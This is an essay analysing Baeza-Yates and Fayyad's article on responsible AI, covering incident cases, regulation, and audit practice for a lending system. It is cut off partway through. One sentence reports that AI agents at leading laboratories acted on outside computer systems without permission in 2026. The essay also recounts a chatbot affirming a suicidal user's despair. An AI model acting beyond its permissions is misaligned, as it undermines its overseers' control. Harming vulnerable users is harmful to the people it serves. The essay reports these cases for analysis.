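# "Responsible AI: An Urgent Mandate" by Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Usama Fayyad: its argument, its recommendations and the evidence

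## The article, its authors and the institute behind it

"Responsible AI: An Urgent Mandate" is a 2024 article by the computer scientists Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Usama Fayyad, published in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine of the engineering society IEEE (volume 39, number 1, pages 12 to 17). Baeza-Yates and Fayyad argue that organizations are rushing to adopt artificial intelligence, that they must adopt responsible AI practices now, and that many do not know how to do so.

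Responsible AI means building and using AI so that it benefits people, society and the environment, with institutions answerable for the harm it does. Many of these institutions are deploying organizations, meaning companies or public bodies that use an AI system in their work, whether or not they built it. One example is a hospital that buys software to sort X-rays. When the article came out, both authors held senior posts at the Institute for Experiential AI at Northeastern University in Boston. The institute researches AI and advises companies for a fee.

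### The authors

Baeza-Yates, who comes from Chile, became known for his work on search. He developed Shift-Or, a well-known algorithm for finding a pattern in a text, and wrote *Modern Information Retrieval* with Berthier Ribeiro-Neto. When he won an award from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), UPF (2026), the Barcelona university where he teaches, described the book as the most widely used textbook in the field. He was vice-president of research at Yahoo Labs from 2006 to 2016. Search is closely tied to bias, because a search engine determines what people see and then learns from what they click, so a page that starts near the top tends to stay there. In 2018 Baeza-Yates published an article on bias on the web, and in 2022 he was a lead author of the ACM's principles for responsible algorithmic systems.

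Baeza-Yates's *Brief Curriculum Vitae* lists him as the institute's director of research from January 2021 to March 2025. In 2026 he is chief search scientist at the AI search company You.com and a part-time professor at KTH in Stockholm, UPF and the University of Chile, according to *Ricardo Baeza-Yates*, a profile from Vienna's technical university (TU Wien DIGHUM).

Fayyad works in data mining, the search for useful patterns in large data sets. He founded a machine-learning group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, held leadership posts at Microsoft, became Yahoo's first chief data officer and later held the same post at Barclays Bank, according to Northeastern University's *Usama Fayyad*. He came to Northeastern in 2020 as the institute's first director and was its executive director when the article appeared. He is now the university's senior vice provost for AI and data strategy. He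 also chairs Open Insights, a consulting firm he founded in 2008 to help companies make money from AI and data.

Both men worked for years at large companies before they began advising companies from a university. That may be why their article gives business reasons for responsible AI as well as moral ones.

### The argument

This account of the argument is based on the article's abstract. Baeza-Yates and Fayyad begin by saying that AI is spreading quickly and that people expect more of the organizations that use it. The harms are already visible, and regulation is coming. Public services and regulated institutions have to be especially careful, since they must not make biased or inaccurate decisions about the people who depend on them. Companies also stand to gain from responsible practices, which can set them apart from their rivals, make them more efficient and keep them out of legal trouble.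 But many organizations do not know how to act on any of this, so Baeza-Yates and Fayyad conclude that these organizations need a comprehensive approach now.

"Responsible AI: An Urgent Mandate" gives moral, legal and commercial reasons for responsible AI, and the moral reason holds even without the other two. If a benefits office used software that wrongly marked some claimants as frauds, it would be wronging them even if there were no law on AI and the claimants had nowhere else to go. The moral reason is also a reason to act quickly, because those claimants would already be losing money. Baeza-Yates was making this case before the boom in generative AI. In February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT, he said in *On Responsible AI. Interview with Ricardo Baeza-Yates* (Zicari, 2022) that AI "can be a cluster bomb" whose benefits go to the rich while the poor suffer the results,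 and that developers should deal with ethical problems at the start instead of waiting for trouble.

The moral reason, though, persuades only people who already care. The law can compel the others, but only where it applies and regulators enforce it. If legislators postpone a statute, acting becomes less urgent, although older laws against discrimination still apply.

The commercial reason for responsible AI is the least secure. Responsible practices give a company legal safety only where there is a law to break, and they distinguish it less as rivals adopt them too. Their effect on efficiency depends on the case, since a review saves money if it catches a bad system early but is an added expense if the system is harmless. Where a careless system earns more than a careful one, the commercial reason favors the careless one. It would be a poor basis for the whole mandate, though it may well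 be the best way to get a board of directors to listen.

The step from "many organizations do not know how" to "they need a comprehensive approach" does not follow by logic alone. An organization that does not know how to run a system safely could also run fewer systems, or none, or could repair the one that does the most damage and leave the rest for later. Baeza-Yates and Fayyad need a further premise, that piecemeal repairs fail because the problems come from how an organization chooses, buys and supervises its systems in general. That premise is plausible, but it needs evidence from organizations.

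The institute's staff have some evidence of this kind from their own clients. Cansu Canca, the philosopher who directs the institute's work on responsible AI, said in a 2022 interview that AI ethics seemed "mysterious" to a lot of companies (Northeastern University, *Northeastern launches AI Ethics Advisory Board*). Her colleague Matthew Sample spoke of partners who come to the institute and "don't know where to start" (Institute for Experiential AI, *A Make or Break Year for Responsible AI*, 2024). Both were surely describing what they saw, but an advisory service's clients are a poor sample of organizations at large, because those that seek an adviser are mostly the ones that feel lost.

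### Why "responsible"

Other writers use the terms "ethical AI" or "trustworthy AI", often for the same practices. Baeza-Yates rejects both terms. He explained his reasons at length in 2023 and has repeated them since, most recently in slides for a February 2026 workshop in Washington.

He argues against calling AI "ethical" because ethics is a human trait. In his view, a machine is not a moral agent and does not weigh right and wrong, and calling it ethical hides the humans who did the weighing. He said at a conference of Python programmers in 2024 that "ethical AI doesn't exist", according to the transcript in PyCon DE's *Ten Key Questions that a Company Should Ask to have Responsible AI*.

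Baeza-Yates objects to the word "trustworthy" partly on grounds of honesty, since it asks people to trust AI systems that sometimes fail. He has compared the phrase to an airline selling its tickets as trustworthy aviation, which would make a sensible passenger nervous. In the Washington slides, *Responsible AI & AI Governance*, Baeza-Yates (2026) adds that the word puts the burden on the user. This seems the better point, because if somebody relies on a "trustworthy" system and is harmed, the discussion shifts to whether that person should have relied on it.

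Baeza-Yates concedes that responsibility is also a human trait, but he argues that the law long ago extended it to institutions, so a company can owe a duty and be held liable for breaching it. He uses "responsible" in that sense, to describe the institution rather than the machine.

His answer does show that "responsible AI" need not be a confused term. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian, the question of which company is responsible has a definite answer and can lead to compensation, while asking whether the car was ethical tells us little. But the same reasoning would also justify the terms he rejects. All three adjectives grammatically describe the AI, so if "responsible AI" can be short for AI whose makers and users are responsible, then "ethical AI" can be short for AI whose makers behaved ethically, and "trustworthy AI" for AI from institutions that have earned trust.

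The word "responsible" still has a practical advantage. Responsibility can be enforced through fines, lawsuits and dismissals, and it falls on the party that chose to use the system. No court can order the public to trust a system. The preference for "responsible" therefore makes sense as a decision about who should bear the burden, but it does not hold up as a thesis about which human words may be applied to machines.

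The word can also lose that advantage in use. BRAID, a British research programme on responsible AI, traces the label to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms took it up. BRAID's *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* calls it a "reassuring-sounding banner" for research meant to bring AI products closer to what society expected of them. By this account, companies first adopted the word to describe their own efforts, and no outside body had to hold them to it. Baeza-Yates's old institute, the Institute for Experiential AI, also still uses the rival term, listing "trustworthiness" next to responsibility among its fundamental pillars in its description of itself.

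### The institute and its services

Northeastern University announced the institute in October 2019 with $50 million of its own money and a plan to hire up to 30 faculty members. Its stated purpose was to create AI that helps people rather than replacing them. The university planned for the institute to develop technologies with companies, governments and non-profit groups, drawing on the employers that already took its students on work placements. The institute's name reflects its purpose. "Experiential AI is our code word for 'humans in the loop,'" Fayyad said in Northeastern University's *Why responsible AI is important to the future of business*. Baeza-Yates prefers to say that humans are in charge and the computers are in the loop. His wording gives people more authority, since a person can be in the loop without having the power to stop it.

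The institute had been building up its work on responsible AI for some years before the article appeared. In July 2022 it opened an AI Ethics Advisory Board of more than 40 experts, co-chaired by Baeza-Yates and Canca. An organization with an ethical question about an AI system sends in a request, and the board assigns a small team with the relevant expertise. Kelly reported in *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance* that the client pays a consulting fee for the experts' time, and that the chairs can turn down a request if they see a conflict of interest or have ethical concerns.

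The board has no power over its clients. Baeza-Yates said at the launch that it would help organizations decide what questions to ask and how to answer them, and that then "they're on their own", though it might publish its advice if a technology was risky. TechTarget's *New AI ethics advisory board will deal with challenges* includes outside opinions. The analyst Kashyap Kompella welcomed the board because, until then, mostly large organizations had one, but he thought such a board works only if it can change how a company designs and uses its product. Nigel Duffy, who had led AI work at the accounting firm EY, expected some companies to keep sensitive questions about bias in-house. He also pointed out that the board was essentially an academic group, and suggested that it could be most useful as a link to the communities that AI systems affect.

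In October 2023 the institute held a workshop, followed the next day by a business conference. Baeza-Yates and Canca led the workshop, where more than 40 invited experts tried to settle what any framework for responsible AI must contain. Canca wanted a minimum standard that every framework should meet and did not expect one framework to fit everybody. The organizers planned a joint white paper, according to the Institute for Experiential AI's *Workshop Charts the Course for Responsible AI* (2023). One guest, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, said that terms like "responsible AI" are vague and that people at such meetings work to make them specific. The conference brought in executives from Google, McDonald's, Intuit and T-Mobile. Fayyad said there that most of the interesting developments in AI had come from companies, because they have the data, the problems and the motivation, and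 that academics should therefore go to them, according to the Institute for Experiential AI's *Key Lessons Learned from Leading with AI, Responsibly* (2023).

KDD, a large annual conference on data mining, held a day on responsible AI in August 2024, and the published summary of the day, *Responsible AI Day* (2024), cites the article. The citation is weak evidence that the article had caught on, because the summary cites only three works and Baeza-Yates contributed to all of them. KDD held another responsible AI day in 2025, which grew out of a Canadian training programme.

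Under the name Responsible AI Practice, the institute sells services very similar to the measures the article recommends. In February 2024, around the time the article appeared, it offered a "maturity assessment" (a check of how ready an organization is, with a plan of action), help with governance, reviews of particular AI systems, advice from the board, and training for staff and executives. Its later client work includes an assessment and road map for a state news organization. The services brochure, Northeastern University's *Ready to Deploy AI Responsibly?*, lists Baeza-Yates on the team and includes the sentence "The time to ensure a comprehensive RAI [responsible AI] implementation is now," which is more or less the article's conclusion.

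The authors also had interests of their own. Fayyad had his consulting firm, and Baeza-Yates worked part-time at the institute and spent the rest of his time consulting, "particularly in responsible AI", according to his website in spring 2024. Baeza-Yates has since co-founded or helped to run ventures in the same area, including Theodora AI, a startup that works on bias in technology.

Baeza-Yates justified the advisory board by arguing that a company's internal ethics board has a conflict of interest. He is right, since employees who block a product may harm their careers. But an outside board that charges its clients also has a conflict, though a milder one, because a client who dislikes the advice need not come back. The chairs' right to refuse a request does not remove this conflict. The Institute for Experiential AI's *AI Ethics Advisory Board* nevertheless advertises the board's guidance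 as "conflict-free".

This commercial interest does not make the article wrong, and advisers do see problems that outsiders miss. But it is a stronger reason to doubt some claims than others. Anyone can check whether AI systems have harmed people, and whether laws are coming, in records that the institute does not control. The claims that organizations do not know what to do, and that they need a comprehensive programme at once, also bring in clients, so the authors' word is not enough to establish them. The interest may also influence which remedy the article recommends, because an adviser earns more from an organization that sets up a programme than from one that decides it can do without the AI system.

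## Incident records and laws: was it urgent?

In their abstract, Baeza-Yates and Fayyad support the claim of urgency with a list of harms: damage to mental health, misinformation, lost jobs, and economic and law-enforcement problems. On the law, they point to the European Union, China and the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The list of harms alone does not establish urgency, since an organization could wait if the harms were very rare or if delay made nothing worse.

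In *Responsible AI*, a Vienna lecture some months before the article appeared, Baeza-Yates (2023) used two cases that fit the list: the suicide of a Belgian man who had confided in a chatbot, and a scandal over childcare benefits in the Netherlands. Both cases are real, though he got a detail of the first wrong and his figure for the second is now too low.

### A death in Belgium

For *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), the newspaper La Libre interviewed the man's widow and read his saved conversations. It reported that he was a health researcher in his thirties with two young children, and that he had become obsessed with climate change. For the last six weeks of his life (Baeza-Yates's slide has six months), he talked day and night with a chatbot called Eliza. Its replies agreed with nearly everything he wrote. When he worried about his wife and children, the chatbot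 answered that they were dead. Eventually he offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would look after the planet, and none of its replies discouraged him.

His widow is convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot, and a psychiatrist who saw him occasionally thought the same, but nobody can test that. He had already gone through a bad period a year earlier, before he used Eliza. His wife urged him to go to an emergency department then, and the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him.

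The case is stronger evidence that the company neglected safety than that the chatbot caused the death. After the death, the chatbot's founder said that users who express suicidal thoughts now get a message directing them to prevention services, according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*. The message might not have saved this man, but the company could easily have added it before he died. The company was also the kind of organization the article addresses, one that deploys AI, because it had built its chatbot on GPT-J, an open-source language model made by others.

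### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch case is far larger, and official documents support it. The Dutch tax office pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance. In 2013 it began using a machine-learning model to estimate from dozens of indicators how likely an application was to contain errors. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. If a parent's score was high, the office suspended the benefit and an official checked the application by hand. The official could not see what had produced the score, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

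The office's own rules then caused much of the harm. A missing signature was enough for it to reclaim everything a family had received, which easily came to tens of thousands of euros. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, they presumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the family could no longer repay in instalments. The office also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, so it had a reason to keep accusing people. Some families lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

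Later that year the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three unlawful uses of nationality data, including the indicator in the model. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the indicator was discriminatory and was in use from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The minister admitted the violations.

Baeza-Yates's slide gives the number of families as 26,000. By the end of 2025 the government had recognized 43,753 parents as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The awards total nearly €1.8 billion, more than 600 times the fine.

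Amnesty International attributes the scandal to a mixture of harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and officials who ignored warnings, and describes the model as a small but important part of it. If the office had picked parents by lottery, it would still have ruined some of them over a missing signature. The nationality indicator made it more likely that those parents were foreigners. An audit that removed the indicator would have ended that discrimination but not the harsh treatment, so a piecemeal repair would have failed, at least for this one public body.

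Delay also caused harm here. The tax office had not assessed the model's effects on human rights before using it. The data protection authority received a tip in April 2017 that the office might be processing applicants' dual nationality, and the citizenship indicator stayed in the model for another eighteen months.

### Jobs and inequality

Lost jobs are harder to document, because no one can identify who would have filled a job that a company never advertised. In September 2026 Baeza-Yates told the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio that most of the jobs now disappearing are the easiest to get, including graduates' first jobs after university. He fears that people will find it hard to become apprentices, and that without apprenticeships no one will become a master.

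In the same interview, republished as Grupo de Diarios América's *La IA ha aumentado la desigualdad económica y también la brecha digital*, he said that AI has increased economic inequality, much as he had warned in 2022. He added that half the world's people cannot use generative AI, for reasons such as lacking an internet connection or not speaking a widely used language.

Baeza-Yates's worry about apprentices is plausible, but his evidence is a rise in US youth unemployment, which could have other causes. It is also unclear what an organization deploying AI should do about it. A company could replace its junior staff with software that passes every test for bias and accuracy. Baeza-Yates thinks the direction will be hard to change without coordinated global action, which no company's responsible AI programme can provide.

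### What the incident counts can show

Two cases are too few to tell how common such harms are. Two public trackers collect reports of AI incidents, meaning events in which the use of an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Baeza-Yates cites both trackers in his 2026 Washington slides.

Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database, and editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event under one number. Daniel Atherton, who writes up the database's new entries, reported 148 additions between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1618, but many of them concern older events (Atherton, 2026).

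The other tracker belongs to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and is largely automatic. It uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software then helps label each event as an incident or as a hazard, which is an event that could plausibly have led to harm. In November 2026 the monitor showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards.

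One tracker has nearly twelve times as many entries as the other, although both are meant to cover AI harms around the world. The gap comes partly from their different definitions and partly from how they collect entries. The automatic labels can also be wrong. In OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), the summary says the chatbot Eliza ran on GPT-J, but the explanation below it calls Eliza a ChatGPT-based chatbot.

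Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. But calculating a rate of harm requires a denominator, such as the number of decisions AI systems made or the number of people they affected, and neither this database nor the OECD's tracker has one. If incidents rose by half while the use of AI tripled, each use would on average have become safer. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. That doesn't establish that AI has become safer, because a wave of news about product launches would also lower the share.

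The numerator, the count of recorded incidents, is no better, because it depends on what journalists cover and what editors have time to enter. In his slides, Baeza-Yates gives the OECD monitor's counts by country: 2,410 for the United States, 617 for Britain and 335 for China. Per person, the American figure is about thirty times the Chinese one. A freer press and a news service that may be better at finding stories in English seem likelier explanations than AI harming Americans thirty times as often.

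The counts also depend on how and when editors add cases. Atherton's batch includes a cluster of reports from Kosovo, which reflects how the editors worked and need not mean that anything unusual happened there. Editors also keep adding old cases, so the totals for past years continue to change, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns. Incidents vary in scale too, but a count of events gives one man's death the same weight as a scandal with more than 43,000 recognized victims.

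It is safer to read the trackers as records of what the press has reported. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the data this way, sorting reports into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of coverage over time. The records still prove that serious harms happen, and a hospital or a bank can use them to learn how a system like its own has failed elsewhere. But it cannot use them to work out how likely its own system is to fail, and without that it's hard to say how quickly a typical organization needs to act.

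In the best-known incidents of 2026, AI agents at leading laboratories acted on outside computer systems without permission. These incidents arose largely in the developers' own testing and internal use, as Anthropic described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Baeza-Yates and Fayyad were writing for organizations that adopt AI, so the incidents do little to support or weaken their argument.

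### The laws that came

In January 2024, staff at the Institute for Experiential AI were confident that regulation had arrived. They wrote in *What's Next for Responsible AI in 2024?* (2024) that the era of simply posting codes of ethics online was over, but that the concrete effect of the new rules remained to be seen. Nearly three years later, that effect has been very different in the three places named in the abstract.

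China already had binding rules, so there was little need to predict them. Since March 2022, companies that use recommendation algorithms have had to let users switch the recommendations off, and they may not use the algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have been responsible for what it produces, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. Companies that break these rules face penalties. But the generative AI rules also require content to uphold "core socialist values", so they serve censorship as well as safety. They also exempt organizations that use such systems only internally, such as a factory that uses a chatbot to help its engineers.

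The European Union passed the law that Baeza-Yates and Fayyad expected. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, about half a year after their article, and some of its duties for organizations that deploy AI already apply. Since February 2025, these organizations may not use AI for a short list of banned purposes, such as inferring their employees' emotions (except for medical or safety reasons). A duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they work with began the same day, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 that governments only encourage this instead. Since August 2026, organizations have also had to disclose the deepfakes they publish.

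The heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, lending and public benefits. An organization that uses one must monitor how it works, keep its logs, tell people when it is used to help make decisions about them, and assign competent people to oversee it. Public bodies must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices. A benefits office with a model like the Dutch one therefore still has a year before these duties apply. The main legal deadline turned out to be almost four years after the article came out.

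In August 2026, the Commission gained stronger powers over companies that supply general-purpose models, including the power to fine them up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access...*. A bank that only uses such a model does not face these fines.

In his 2023 lecture, Baeza-Yates raised a different objection to the European approach, that the law sorts systems into classes although risk is a continuous variable. A system just below the line can be almost as dangerous as one just above it, yet its user escapes nearly all the duties. He is right, but a law has to draw lines somewhere for organizations to know what it requires of them.

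European organizations had a legal reason to act well before any of this. The Dutch authority based its fines on the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, and on the national law that preceded it. The same lecture covers Article 22 of that regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. Article 22 helps less where an official makes the final decision, as in the Dutch checks. The authority did not need it, because the general requirement to handle personal data lawfully and fairly was enough, but it acted too late for the parents.

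The prediction was least accurate in Washington. The White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, with five principles that included protection from algorithmic discrimination and access to a human alternative. It was not binding, and Congress never turned it into law. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which the institute's staff had listed among the new regulations. The federal government has since turned to voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters (December 2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Hiring an outside auditor goes much further than posting a code of ethics on a website. But the commitments apply only to these companies, which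 develop AI or make the chips for it, and not to a hospital that buys software from one of them.

Some states and cities have gone further. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit. Since January 2026 California has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, a safeguard that Eliza's makers added only after a death. In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, then postponed it before it took effect. The legal urgency for an American organization therefore depends on where it operates and what it uses AI for.

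## The recommended measures, worked through a lending system

Baeza-Yates and Fayyad recommend a three-part approach: a strategy road map, an assessment of the organization's models, processes and products, and training for people at different levels. Along the way, they say, organizations should identify problems, set up safeguards and conduct ethical impact assessments. These are structured reviews of whom a system may help or harm and whether it should exist, ideally done before anyone builds it.

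The three parts closely match the Puzzle-solving in Ethics (PiE) model, which Canca developed in 2018 at AI Ethics Lab, an advisory and research group she founded. In *An Introduction to Responsible AI*, a 2023 article in European Review, Baeza-Yates wrote that the institute uses this model and that it covers governance, the product and skills. The road map corresponds to governance, the assessment to the product and the training to skills.

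### What each part involves

The road map comes first. According to AI Ethics Lab's *The PiE Model*, advisers look at how the organization makes decisions about AI, its current projects and its staff's skills, then draw up an action plan. The plan leads to a governance structure with trained staff responsible for ethics, a procedure for bringing questions to them, and a record of past decisions to use as precedents. The institute's services brochure, from Northeastern University, advises companies to build this structure before adding any tools. That order makes sense because a bias test is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on the result.

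Most of the work of identifying problems happens during the assessment, which deals with particular systems. Ethicists go through a system with its developers and managers, list the risks and look for ways to redesign it. They start at the research stage and return when the organization deploys or updates the system. The safeguards should be ready before launch. Northeastern University's examples of safeguards are human review of high-stakes decisions, filters on a system's output and clear documentation of its limits.

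In training, developers learn to spot ethical problems early, executives learn to weigh them in business decisions, and the staff who use a system learn its limits. Of the three measures, training has the results that are hardest to check, because a certificate shows only that somebody attended a course.

Canca's PiE model differs slightly from the article in treating processes mainly as governance, while the article assesses them together with models and products. A more serious tension is over who can reject a product. According to AI Ethics Lab, Canca wanted to replace "ethics policing", meaning reviews and approvals, with ethicists who solve problems alongside developers. Such ethicists will probably hear about more problems, because people hide less from a colleague than from an inspector. But someone who has spent months improving a product is badly placed to recommend dropping it.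 An impact assessment has to be able to end in rejection, and Baeza-Yates's own texts are stricter about this.

### Nine principles and five stages

The strictest of these texts is *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (2022), which Baeza-Yates wrote for the ACM with the computer scientist Jeanna Matthews. It sets out nine principles that apply to any algorithmic system, whether or not it uses AI. A figure in the European Review article assigns the principles and the main tools to stages in a system's life. The table follows the version of that figure in Baeza-Yates's 2023 Vienna slides and his later explanation of it.

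| Stage | Principles | Main tool |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Legitimacy and competency: the organization has the authority, the expertise and a scientific basis for the system | Ethical risk assessment |
| Design, development and operation | Security and privacy; transparency about data, models and tests; interpretability and explainability, for the system in general and for single decisions; maintainability; limiting environmental impacts | Validation and testing, then monitoring |
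| When it fails | Contestability and auditability: people can challenge a decision, and records allow others to check it | Algorithmic audit |
| When it harms | Accountability and responsibility: the organization answers for the decision and repairs the damage | Possibly a court case |

The ninth principle, minimizing harm, applies throughout.

In June 2023 the ACM extended the principles to generative AI. It added four on limits of use, ownership, control of personal data and correctability, adapted four of the existing principles and kept the other five unchanged, according to ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023). In his 2026 slides, Baeza-Yates added the new principles to the figure, along with sandboxes (closed testing environments).

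The figure could mislead a hurried reader about timing. It places contestability at the stage "when it fails", but nobody can challenge a decision that the organization did not record, so logging has to start much earlier. An audit done only after a failure can also come too late, as it would have for the Dutch parents.

### A bank decides whether to use the system

Suppose a bank buys a system that scores loan applications and approves or refuses them. In its first year, the system approves 3,600 of 6,000 applicants in group A (60%) and 1,680 of 4,000 in group B (42%). The groups could be men and women, or citizens and foreigners. The ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's is 42/60, or 0.70, so applicants from group B are 30% less likely to get a loan.

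The impact assessment should happen before the bank buys anything. The bank's credit experts and lawyers would carry it out with people from outside the bank. In his 2022 interview with Zicari, Baeza-Yates said that users, regulators and civil society should be able to check a system's fairness measures and contest them from the design stage on. The assessors would ask whether the data really predict repayment, who stands to lose, and whether a simpler method would do. The assessment produces a written decision to go ahead, change the plan or drop it. Baeza-Yates said at PyCon DE that developers who cannot show that the benefits far outweigh the dangers should not build the system, even if that means losing money.

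In the same talk he criticized banks that refuse recent graduates because young people are riskier on average, and said that no science allows us to average people like this. That goes too far, because a loan officer who has never met an applicant also relies on averages, and without them a bank could lend only to people it already knew. Assessors can ask the narrower question of whether the bank relies on age when it could use better information about the applicant, such as years of rent paid on time.

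The bank should also decide which errors matter most. If it lends to somebody who defaults, it loses money. If it refuses somebody who would have repaid, it loses some interest, but the applicant may lose a home or a business. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore refuse too many people. Baeza-Yates once asked a doctor how many healthy people it was worth examining to avoid missing one who was ill, and the doctor said ten. Baeza-Yates and Matthews write that the best way to set up a system is rarely the most accurate one.

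If the bank's cut-off for approval is 0.80, it refuses an applicant with 0.799 who is practically identical to one it accepts. Baeza-Yates wants systems to be able to answer "I don't know", and the ACM statement recommends that people step in when a system's confidence is low. The bank could send all applications scoring between 0.75 and 0.85 to a loan officer. Those two limits are also arbitrary, but a person would now review an application that falls just below 0.80.

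### What the ratio can prove

An algorithmic audit examines a system's data, behaviour and results against stated criteria. The auditor then lists the findings and the corrections needed. Baeza-Yates wants a third party to audit a system after it fails, but this bank would be better off with an audit before launch and regular audits afterwards. Baeza-Yates also insists that auditors first check whether the system is legitimate, because a technical audit of a system that should not exist makes it look respectable.

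An auditor would find the ratio of 0.70 within minutes. It is a good reason to look further, but it does not prove that the system is unfair. Suppose the auditor divides the applicants by income:

| | Group A: applicants | Group A: approved | Group B: applicants | Group B: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 3,600 | 2,880 (80%) | 960 | 768 (80%) |
| Lower income | 2,400 | 720 (30%) | 3,040 | 912 (30%) |
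| Total | 6,000 | 3,600 (60%) | 4,000 | 1,680 (42%) |

The system approves both groups at the same rate at each income level. The whole gap arises because 60% of applicants in group A have higher incomes, compared with only 24% in group B.

This does not show that the bank is lending fairly either. Income may poorly predict whether people in group B repay. Or group B may earn less because employers discriminate against it, in which case the bank passes the discrimination on. Whether a bank should correct for that is a moral question that it can't answer by calculating a ratio. In *What do Corporations need to Ethically Implement AI?* (2024), Lloyd reports Canca saying that companies bring her a model and ask whether it is fair, and that she has to tell them there are "different definitions".

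Under one definition, a system is fair if it makes the same mistakes about both groups. The bank can't fully check this, because it will learn which of its 5,280 borrowers repay but never which of the 4,720 people it refused would have done so. It could learn more by lending to 100 applicants from each group who fell just short of the cut-off. If 95 of those in group B repaid and only 85 of those in group A, group B would be facing a higher standard for the same loan. That would be much stronger evidence of unfairness than the ratio of 0.70. The bank would lose money on the loans that weren't repaid. Baeza-Yates gives online shops similar advice, telling them to show customers less popular products even at a loss, since otherwise the shops only learn about the products they already promote.

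### Monitoring and appeals

Monitoring starts at launch and continues for as long as the system is in use. Every month, the staff who run the system would check whether applicants still resemble the people in its training data, whether borrowers repay as predicted and whether the gap between the groups is growing. If a large local employer closed, for instance, a history of steady wages would suddenly be a much weaker predictor of repayment. Monitoring produces a log and alarms, and the alarms need to lead to action. Baeza-Yates and Matthews ask organizations that find a problem to write down what they will do about it and when they would suspend the system.

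An applicant who appeals wants to know why the bank refused her, whether its information is right and who can change the decision. The Berlin research institute HIIG points out that human analysts can take account of things an algorithm overlooks, such as an income that has dropped only because the applicant is receiving parental benefits. But she can explain the drop only if she knows that the bank refused her because of her income. The ACM statement distinguishes real explanations from rationalizations made up afterwards. If the bank told her the reason was her income when her short credit history had lowered the score, she would contest the wrong point.

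She also needs to be able to reach a person. Baeza-Yates cites the French town of Bitche, whose page Facebook took down in 2021 because of the town's name. Facebook took three weeks to fix the mistake, and he blames the lack of a human in the process.

Appeals can reveal faults that an audit misses. An auditor checks the groups somebody thought to check, and Baeza-Yates warns that bias against, say, women from one region may stay hidden until one of them complains. But the bank could not take a small number of appeals as a sign of fairness, because most people who are refused a loan probably just try another bank.

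### Who answers for a wrong refusal

Accountability is the duty of named people or institutions to answer for a system's decisions and repair the harm they cause. Baeza-Yates and Matthews hold that an organization is accountable for the decisions of the algorithms it uses, even when it cannot explain how they produced a result, and that it is responsible for the whole system as deployed. So the bank has to answer to the applicant and cannot send her to the software vendor, though it may have its own claim against the vendor. The ACM statement leaves legal liability to lawmakers and the courts.

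Someone inside the bank must also answer for the system's decisions. Baeza-Yates told Zicari that the institute identifies "the humans with real executive power" who are accountable when a system goes wrong. At the bank, that would be the executive who approved the system and its cut-off. Without such a rule, the blame tends to fall on whoever handled the decision last. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Uber settled with her family, and the safety driver, who had been watching a video, took the legal blame. Baeza-Yates thinks Uber and the driver both bore some responsibility. A loan officer who has to confirm forty refusals in a morning is in a similar position to that driver.

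If an appeal shows that the system misreads parental benefits, the bank should repair the harm by reconsidering that application and searching the other 4,719 refusals for the same mistake.

### Can human reviewers catch the errors?

The bank might promise that a person will check every refusal. This is the most familiar form of human oversight, and it is close to what Fayyad means by "humans in the loop". He told Northeastern University that companies like Google hire large numbers of people to review what their models produce.

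Reviewing all 4,720 refusals at 15 minutes each would take 1,180 hours, or about 30 weeks of full-time work for one person. A bank with more than 5,000 new borrowers a year can afford that. The more serious objection is that the reviewers may not catch the errors.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people judged pretrial cases with and without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in their decisions. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI models that favoured applicants of certain races. Their choices mirrored the models' bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*,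 though the bias in their choices was 13% lower when they first took a test of their unconscious bias.

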